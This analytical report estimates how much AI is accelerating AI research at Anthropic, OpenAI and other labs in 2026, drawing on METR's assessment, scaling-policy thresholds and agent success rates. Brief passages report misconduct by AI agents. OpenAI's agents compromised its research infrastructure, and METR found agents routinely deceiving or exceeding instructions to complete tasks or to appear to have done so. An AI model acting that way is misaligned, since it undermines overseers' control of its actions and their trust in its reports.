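The other three measures are AI's scores on research tests, its role in major decisions, and the actions it may take without approval. They track what AI can do or is allowed to do, which may be quite different from how much time it saves.

Chan and colleagues warn that automation and the speed of research may not rise together. AI could take over almost every task while one step that only people can do, such as choosing research directions, still limits the pace. Automation metrics would then be high without much acceleration. If AI later took over that last step, progress might speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed. In Anthropic's index, a rise from 26% to 50% could therefore matter less than a much smaller rise that included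 the slowest step.

The most useful of these metrics for Kwa's calculation would be how researchers divide their time among activities. The share of time that Anthropic's researchers spent coding before AI would replace his assumption of one half. The share they spend now would show whether code and other work are substitutes or complements. For example, if coding went from 50% to 70% of their time, producing 8 times as much code would mean they code 5.7 times as fast and have a researcher uplift of 2.86, before any correction for wordy or unnecessary code.

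## What has Anthropic said about its overall pace of progress?

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its overall progress by "well short of" a factor of two. On 10 November it told the US stock market regulator that it had met its own threshold for a doubling. The measured speedup probably rose less than these two statements suggest, because the November statement is based on both Anthropic's current pace and what it expects from future models.

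### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic estimates this number because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for deciding when its models need stronger precautions. Under the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reaches the threshold for automated AI research if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration".

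The second route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the usual rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The usual rate is either the rate it would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity. And the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration if it continues.

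Anthropic uses "double the rate" to mean two baseline years' worth of progress in a single year. In its example, training compute triples in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of 9 times as much compute. Two such years multiply effective compute by 81 (9 × 9), so a single year at double the rate must also multiply it by 81.

If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, compute still contributes a factor of 3, and better algorithms have to contribute the other 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, research on algorithms would have to go three times as fast, not twice. Under Greenblatt's rule, tripling the speed requires a researcher uplift of about 7.4 with his usual labour exponent of 0.55, or about 39 with an exponent of 0.3.

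The second figure is close to the uplift of about 40 that Anthropic implied in April and that Greenblatt found too high. Anthropic's claim would make sense if the company accepted both the lower exponent and an even split between compute and algorithms. This is a guess at its reasoning, because the policy gives the split only as an illustration.

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold required AI to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out that this was unclear, the company specified in April that it meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity (Anthropic 2026, notes on the changes). Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company replaced simple definitions of its thresholds with more detailed ones.

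The new baseline probably made the threshold harder to reach. Epoch AI found that progress was nearly twice as fast from April 2024 on as it was before. If the months after April 2024 count as progress without significant AI help, Anthropic now has to double that faster pace to reach the threshold.

In another respect, the policy is easier to satisfy than Anthropic's system cards suggest. The Mythos Preview card refers to an "AI-attributable" doubling, which sounds as if AI alone must cause it. Under the policy, other causes can contribute to the doubling, as long as AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it.

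### How to measure a doubling

Anthropic measures its pace of progress partly by how fast scores rise on AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An analyst plots each model's score against a date, fits one straight line to the models before a chosen month and another to the models after it, then divides the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that month and 17 points a year after it, the pace ratio is 1.7.

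A ratio of slopes matches the policy's definition only if each point on the index represents the same amount of progress. If a model's score grows with the logarithm of its effective compute, multiplying effective compute by 81 adds twice as many points as multiplying it by 9, because log 81 = 2 × log 9. But the ratio understates the acceleration if points get harder to gain near the top of the scale, and overstates it if new training methods happen to suit the benchmarks.

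The index also lags behind changes in the pace of research. If researchers start working twice as fast in January and their results take six months to reach a finished model, scores rise at the old rate until July and at double that rate afterwards. A line fitted to the whole year is then only 1.5 times as steep as the old one. Analysts can shorten the delay a little by dating models from the day most employees could use them instead of the day of public release. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did this in its November assessment, which also let it include models that Anthropic never released.

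A few scores also aren't enough to tell a faster trend from a single jump. If an index usually rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds 5 more, that year's rise of 15 points looks like a speedup of 1.5 times, but the next year's rise may be 10 again. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's newer internal models rule out the argument that Mythos was such a jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. He writes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue this, though he was always sceptical of it.

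Anthropic therefore also uses what it calls leading indicators, which are meant to detect acceleration before it shows up in finished models. Outsiders cannot check most of these because the company treats the underlying data as confidential.

### Anthropic's statements in order

| Date (2026) | Where Anthropic stated it | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Claude Mythos Preview | "Well short of" 2 times |
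| August | Risk report, public version | Less than 2 times |
| August | Risk report, private version | Just below 2 times, plausibly more |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku | About 1.7 times |
| 10 November | Filing for its sale of shares | Threshold met, based partly on expectations |

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The report was the first sign that the company considered the question close. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Webull reports that the most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low.

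Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Estimates of the company's pace based on its public models would therefore have missed its latest progress.

Press accounts of the August report describe the factor of two differently. SiliconANGLE quotes the threshold as a doubling of the pace "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", which is a pace ratio. Webull describes Anthropic as doubting that its work goes twice as fast as it would without AI, which is a progress multiplier. The two measures differ if something other than AI has also changed the pace. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speedup, but thought its own models had been "a key factor"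 in keeping the faster trend going.

That distinction between starting a trend and keeping it going greatly affects the answer. For example, a new training method might raise a company's pace from 1 to 1.9 in 2025. By mid-2026 the method's easy gains might have run out, and without AI the pace would have dropped back to 1.2. If AI keeps the pace at 1.9, the progress multiplier is about 1.6 (1.9/1.2), even though AI had no part in the original rise and the pace has not changed since.

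In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises him as writing that recursive self-improvement has been the main driver of AI's advances. Taken literally, this goes further than the August report. If AI causes more than half of all progress, progress would be less than half as fast without it, so the multiplier is already above 2. Amodei may have meant only the recent acceleration, or the whole industry's use of AI, so the summary is weak evidence of a different estimate inside the company.

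The two system cards that followed contain lower figures than the private August report. Mowshowitz reports them as at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku. These are different kinds of estimate, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that the pace fell between July and the autumn. The 1.5 is a lower bound, and the true value could be much higher. The 1.7 is comparable with METR's AECI figure of 1.9, which Mowshowitz says is higher because it includes newer internal models. The highest August figure came from a leading indicator, which should show a speedup sooner than AECI does.

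### What the private August report added

METR reviewed both the public and unredacted versions of the August report's section on automated research. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the unredacted version was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

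METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat.

The public wording accurately described Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold of 2. Suppose the estimates are typically off by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The chance that the true value is above 2 is then 46% if the central estimate is 1.95 and about 14% if it is 1.5. "Less than a factor of 2" describes both estimates, but a company with a threshold at 2 would presumably want to prepare much more urgently if its estimate were 1.95.

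Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower the 46% somewhat. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last day the report covered, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The dispute over the August report was therefore mainly about how Anthropic had presented its uncertainty, since METR and the company did not disagree much about the number.

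### Had Anthropic crossed the line by October?

On 5 November, METR published its review and a broader assessment of Anthropic's pace up to October. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment alongside the policy and wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". Her conclusion is consistent with the majority's view about July because the assessment covered three more months and newer models.

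Whether she is right depends on how one reads the policy. The table applies four readings to METR's figures, a pace ratio of 1.9 with AI causing about 80% of the rise.

| Reading | Calculation | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | METR's estimate | 1.9 |
| Count only the part of the rise that METR attributes to AI | 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Compare with a fast stretch, 20% above the average for that period | 1.9 / 1.2 | 1.6 |
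| Compare with that period without its AI help, if that help was worth 10% | 1.9 × 1.1 | 2.1 |

The 20% and 10% figures are only illustrative. The policy requires a comparison with the company's fastest extended progress rather than its average, which is a reason to use the third row. But staff already used AI in the baseline years, so those years may not count as a period without significant AI help.

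The second row would decide the question under the system card's stricter language, but it matters less under the policy, which requires only that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's 80% easily meets that condition, and a considerably smaller share would too.

The phrase "observe or expect" is the strongest support for Cotra's reading, because it means Anthropic does not have to prove that its pace has already doubled. METR's estimate of 1.9 is too uncertain to distinguish from 2, but if Anthropic's pace was around 1.9 in October and it expected further acceleration, it had good reason to expect a doubling soon. Cotra's reading is weakest on the baseline, because someone who compares today's pace with a faster period could put the speedup at 1.6 and reasonably expect no doubling for some time.

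Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, replied to METR's assessment the day it appeared. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He gave no figure and did not say whether the company had crossed the threshold. He noted METR's view that the pace could by default accelerate further, which is the policy's last condition.

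McCandlish also defended Anthropic's decision to redact much of METR's evidence. He accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. The second reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR or Anthropic on the most important part of the argument. In the same post, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy.

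### The determination of 10 November

The company's first answer came in a legal document. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it had to describe the risks of its business to investors in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Zinner compared three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
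- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

Rodriguez also reports the determination, as does Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which follows an account by the news site Gizmodo. The last two versions are only eight days apart, so a change in the actual pace of research probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Anthropic may have finished an analysis, received new forecasts, or decided to read "expect" more broadly. The METR reports also came out between the two versions. A company selling shares has a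 legal reason to disclose a risk early, which could also have affected the timing.

In the system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. This is reasonable, but it also shows why the threshold is hard to judge one model at a time. Whether the pace has doubled depends on a series of models, so the next one could fall far short of replacing Anthropic's researchers and still arrive early enough to complete the doubling.

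Acting on expectations avoids waiting for benchmark scores, which confirm an acceleration only after the research has happened, when it may already have produced the next model. But nobody outside Anthropic can test the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The material that METR saw but could not publish also included forecasts of future models' results.

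The determination is therefore good evidence that Anthropic takes a doubling seriously, but it adds little to the estimate of the speedup in November 2026, because a company could have made the same statement whether its pace was 1.7 times the baseline and rising or already more than 2 times.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training models. At that point, the company plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and keep logs of all critical work on AI development, which AI would search for threats from staff and models. It had already launched the security projects by April. It also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says it cannot promise to follow them alone. The policy allows Anthropic to pause development, and Playtech reports that Anthropic's founders told investors that safe development might require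 slower progress.

In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. It had written in the Mythos 5.2 card that it planned to publish more soon on trends in acceleration. When Zinner looked on 12 November, neither the company's newsroom nor its policy page had a separate announcement of the determination. The latest dated entry on the policy page was the August risk report.

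## What is known about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta?

There is much less evidence on these three companies than on Anthropic. OpenAI has published two detailed reports on how its researchers use AI, but their main figures describe activity and success rates, not how much faster research goes. For Google DeepMind there is a chart of success rates, and for Meta the main evidence is a general finding by METR. Greenblatt, an outsider, has guessed that AI makes research engineering at OpenAI 1.6 times as fast. A rough calculation from a survey of OpenAI's staff gives a researcher uplift of about 1.4.

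### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as AI that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, chief executive Sam Altman had set the September deadline a year earlier, along with a March 2028 deadline for an automated AI researcher. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

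Much of the published evidence is about how heavily researchers use coding agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rises from near zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise began when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that by October the median was $2,400 a day and the heaviest tenth of users spent at least $23,000 a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

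The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that output for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. The figure appears in a passage about agent usage, so it probably counts what the agents produce. The ratio is so large because that output grew from almost nothing, and it does not mean that research became 124 times faster.

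In mid-August OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If an agent got as much done in an hour as a researcher, the company would have the equivalent of 4.1 times its staff. Under Greenblatt and Lifland's assumption about team size, that would be a researcher uplift of about 2.7 (4.1^0.7), which Greenblatt's rule converts to research going 1.7 times as fast. Agents could get more done than that in an hour, because they write code quickly, or much less, because they often fail.

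OpenAI's researchers also write more code and run more experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI says its available compute had also grown significantly. The company doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with these figures, though it says they fit a broad impression among staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

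Better evidence of time saved comes from technical support at OpenAI. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of its main support channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because attendance fell. A researcher who gets an experiment running again without waiting for a colleague saves time for both of them.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's automation index, warns that delegating tasks to AI does not necessarily mean faster progress. He argues that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefit to users. He also worries that researchers who all consult similar models will converge on similar ideas, so each could become more productive without the field moving faster.

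### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each delegated task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent succeeded. The September analysis used a random 2% of conversations from January to July, according to *Research acceleration*, a LessWrong discussion of the report. The analysis excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

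For the November report, OpenAI estimated that agents' rate of success on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that part of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The figures overstate the models' improvement if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, and understate it if staff began to delegate harder tasks of the same length.

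At a 46% success rate, the time saved depends mostly on how much effort it takes to brief the agent and check its work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and the researcher has to start again whenever the agent fails.

| Time spent briefing and checking | Speedup at 23% success (March) | Speedup at 46% success (October) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 hour | 0.9 times | 1.15 times |

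If checking takes an hour, delegating every such task in March would have slowed the researcher down. In practice, researchers should do better, because they can choose what to delegate and rescue a failing attempt. But checking can take a long time. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

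The success rate also varies by type of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks for monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks for launching them, and 25% of tasks for writing code to run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian technology news report, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments where models are trained and tested.

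Even the 79% may save little time overall. If a team spends 5% of its time on monitoring and agents do 79% of that monitoring without creating other work for the team, the team works only about 4% faster.

### Naam's 15 minutes

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam used the September data to argue that AI is far from doing research by itself. He found that agents succeeded without intervention on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that their 80% time horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026.

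This doesn't establish that the horizon stayed flat from January to July. OpenAI published one chart of success rates over time and another that combined success and intervention rates for the whole period. A reply in the LessWrong discussion points out that the second chart averages the seven months, so it cannot show a trend. OpenAI reported that success rates generally rose in several groups of task length. Naam claims only that the horizon was about 15 minutes for the period as a whole and that July's results were similar to the average. The July results are some evidence that the 80% horizon grew slowly, since steady rapid growth would have put them well above the average.

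Progress on longer tasks can be large even when the 80% horizon is nearly flat. A rough calculation from the November figures treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and assumes, as time-horizon estimates usually do, that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
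| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing some of the short ones. Some of those failures may come from unclear instructions or broken tools, which can cause failure on tasks of any length. The 80% figures are not very reliable because they come from extending the curve far below the shortest task in the calculation, and they depend on only two data points per month.

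In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam later used the November data to estimate an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and tool errors. He argued that the horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than forecasts such as *AI 2027* had predicted, and no longer relied on a comparison with the seven-month average. This claim is easier to defend than a claim of no growth, but it also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate.

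Naam argues more broadly that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to have an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's tests, 16 times the 15 minutes he found inside the company. He accepts that the tasks differ, and notes that experts may need as little as a tenth of the time that METR records for a generally skilled programmer. A tenfold difference would explain most of a 16-fold gap. In November he put the gap at 33-fold, so a tenfold correction would still leave a factor of about 3.

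Neither figure is very useful for estimating how much AI speeds up research today. An agent that needs one short correction during a six-hour task has failed to work autonomously, but it may still have saved the researcher most of six hours. Naam set out to answer whether AI could run a long research project unaided, and his horizon is more relevant to that question.

### What OpenAI's staff would give up

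The most useful evidence on speedup is a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The trade-off resembles the hypothetical choice in Greenblatt's definition of researcher uplift, so the answers can be converted into estimates of uplift.

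If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as a full team without them, the agents make up for the missing people. Using Greenblatt and Lifland's assumption about team size again:

researcher uplift = (1/0.6)^0.7 = 1.43

research speed, from the headcount answer = 1.43^0.55 = 1.22

research speed, from the compute answer = (1/0.7)^0.45 = 1.17

The two answers agree closely under Greenblatt's rule, and would agree almost exactly if labour and compute both had exponents of 0.5. With a labour exponent of 0.3, the headcount answer implies 1.11 and the compute answer implies 1.28. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for exponents close to Greenblatt's, although staff may have picked similar round numbers for both questions.

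The true speedup over having no AI could be larger. Some people may have assumed they could still use older models, in which case they valued only the newest agents' advantage over those models. People may also dislike losing colleagues for reasons unrelated to output, which would make them offer to give up fewer.

A smaller poll suggests a larger gain. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. If that engineer were as useful as another researcher, adding them would double a one-person team, for an uplift of about 1.6, plus whatever the older model contributed. The new model's uplift would then be higher still for almost everyone polled. But an engineer who has to learn the project may be much less useful than an established colleague, so the new model's uplift could be below 1.6.

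Anthropic's staff gave answers as high as 12 in the same autumn. It seems unlikely that Anthropic's tools are eight times as useful as OpenAI's, so the way the question was asked probably explains much of the difference. People asked about giving up colleagues have to consider what the agents' work is worth, but when asked about productivity they can count everything the agents produce, including every dashboard, regardless of its value.

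OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas in its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. These accounts suggest that AI had begun to help with more than implementation, but they don't measure the time it saved.

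### Pace, and the cost of using agents

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a pace ratio comes from its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the most advanced models have improved by 16.4 points a year on this index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.17, but the periods overlap, so this ratio understates any acceleration. If both figures described the same models, and the 14-point average covered two years with August 2025 at the midpoint, the first year's pace would have been 11.6 points and the ratio 1.4. The two versions of the index may also differ, and neither ratio measures how much of the acceleration AI caused.

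Any estimate for OpenAI in 2026 should also allow for the research time it lost because of its agents. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. If a lab with a progress multiplier of 1.2 lost two full weeks of research a year, its multiplier would fall to about 1.15. OpenAI lost less than two full weeks because other work continued. When new security rules in August cut the computing power going to Astra-class models by 59%, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models within a week.

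### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released its Gemini Argon model. Naam uses it to estimate that agents at Google have an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on real work. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the agents are improving. OpenAI's higher figure of 16 minutes doesn't show that its agents are better, because Naam adjusted that figure upwards and the two companies' researchers may delegate different work.

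The evidence on Meta is even less specific. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, using information from the companies about how they used these models. It found that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies but were much weaker at tasks that require strategic judgement. The agents also routinely used deception or exceeded their instructions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them, which means their work needs more checking.

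METR's finding describes the kind of work agents do, and it does not separate Meta from the other three companies. It is consistent with engineering going either 1.2 or 2 times as fast.

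## What did METR find when it examined Anthropic in 2026?

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until a year earlier, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. The public evidence supports the acceleration fairly well, but it supports the claim about the cause much less well, partly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published the findings on 5 November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

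### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people, which over eleven weeks comes to roughly six months of one person's work. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

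According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic shared not only benchmark scores but also figures on training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the efficiency of its training methods over time. It also shared records of which employees had contributed to which advances, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. The agreed scope of the staff interviews left out the most sensitive topics.

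*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own test scores for those models. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it considered the company's best-informed people on measuring acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the results. Their help probably made the assessment more accurate, but it also means that Anthropic prepared part of the evidence. However, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so it was not trying to confirm a view it already held.

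METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

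Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

METR used the same access to check Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

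### How METR got 1.9

For its main calculation, METR fitted one line to Anthropic's AECI scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The later line rises by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's reworking of METR's graph. METR's ratio of 1.9 then implies that the earlier line rose by about 15 points a year:

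29 / 15 = 1.9

The later line includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

These models have a large influence because scores at the end of the fitted line affect its slope the most. If Anthropic had produced ten models at equal intervals over the year and the last one had scored 3 points higher, the line would be about 1.5 points a year steeper and the ratio would rise by 0.1. METR could look at sample tasks and at how Anthropic had graded the answers, but nobody outside the company can test the models independently.

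METR's 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it extends further above 1.9 than below it. This is normal when the denominator of a fraction is uncertain. If the old pace was 12 points a year instead of 15, the ratio is 2.4, and if it was 18, the ratio is 1.6. The same 3-point error in the current pace changes the ratio less, to 1.7 or 2.1, so a good estimate of the acceleration depends more on Anthropic's old pace than on its current one.

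The interval assumes that METR analysed the data in the right way. Other reasonable choices widen the range considerably.

| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

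Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offers for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's figures may understate how fast it was progressing before October 2025, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point, and 1.4 may be nearer the truth. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case those companies' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress, and 1.9 is the better estimate. METR did not choose between the two explanations.

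The overall judgement of about 2 is subjective. It reflects the view of most METR staff on the project, after disagreement within the team, and takes into account the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Two years' worth of progress at the old pace would take about 18 months at the low end of the range (1.3 times that pace) and 8 months at the high end (3 times).

### A jump or a steeper climb?

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier models, a lead of about five months at the old pace. Opus 4.7 came out later but was only 1 point above that line. One would expect this if Mythos Preview was a single unusually strong model and the pace of research had not changed.

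A jump probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration, because scores have kept climbing quickly with newer models, but it may explain part of it. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a new slope, and this matched the scores quite well. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the faster climb began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for a better model to affect research. A cruder calculation, subtracting 5.8 points from the year's 29, leaves about 23, or 1.5 times the old pace. On these figures, roughly a third of METR's acceleration was a one-time gain.

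dprkay's other versions show how much the result depends on which models one includes. Anthropic's Opus models on their own improved by about 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos line at 27 to 29. That cannot last, since the Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos models. dprkay suspects that Anthropic was using Mythos to help train Opus, which would let Opus catch up quickly for a while. The graph may also contain fewer independent results than it appears to. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public models and score within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model.

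All of this comes from one forum user, dprkay, who read the values off a published graph and accepts that the whole pattern could be noise. It still seems a fair reason to estimate the lasting change in pace at somewhat below 1.9.

The current pace could also be higher, because two straight lines give only the average pace in each period. If the acceleration was gradual, that average understates the current pace. For example, if Anthropic's pace rose steadily from 1 to 2.8 times its old level over the year, the average would be only 1.9. dprkay guesses a milder acceleration, to about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and about 2 times by November. One reason METR gives for why its estimate might be too low is that there were signs some growth rates had recently increased again.

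### Why October 2025?

METR chose the date to split the data when it already had a year of scores from after that date. This makes a speedup look more convincing than it is, because an analyst who can pick any date will usually find one after which even a steady but noisy trend seems to speed up.

In a study of whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI compared seven kinds of trend, from a single straight line to an exponential curve. For one of them, software looks for a possible break and keeps it only if it improves a score called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better. Leaving out a constant, the formula is

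BIC = n × ln(squared error) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of models and k is the number of values that the analyst fits. Adding a break means fitting two more values, its date and the new slope. With 15 models, a break has to reduce the squared error by at least 30% to be worth keeping. If the models are evenly spaced, a bend from 15 to 29 points a year would reduce it by about 40% when individual models typically lie 3 points off the trend, but by only about 27% when they lie 4 points off. METR's bend would therefore probably pass such a test, though not by a wide margin. Mythos Preview's 5.8 points show that scores can stray quite far.

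Anthropic's earlier line raises a doubt about the date. The company fitted it to eight models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. That is no steeper than METR's line, which stopped in October 2025. The two lines may start at different dates, and Anthropic may have revised the index in between. But if the lines are comparable, the scores showed little sign of faster progress until Mythos Preview.

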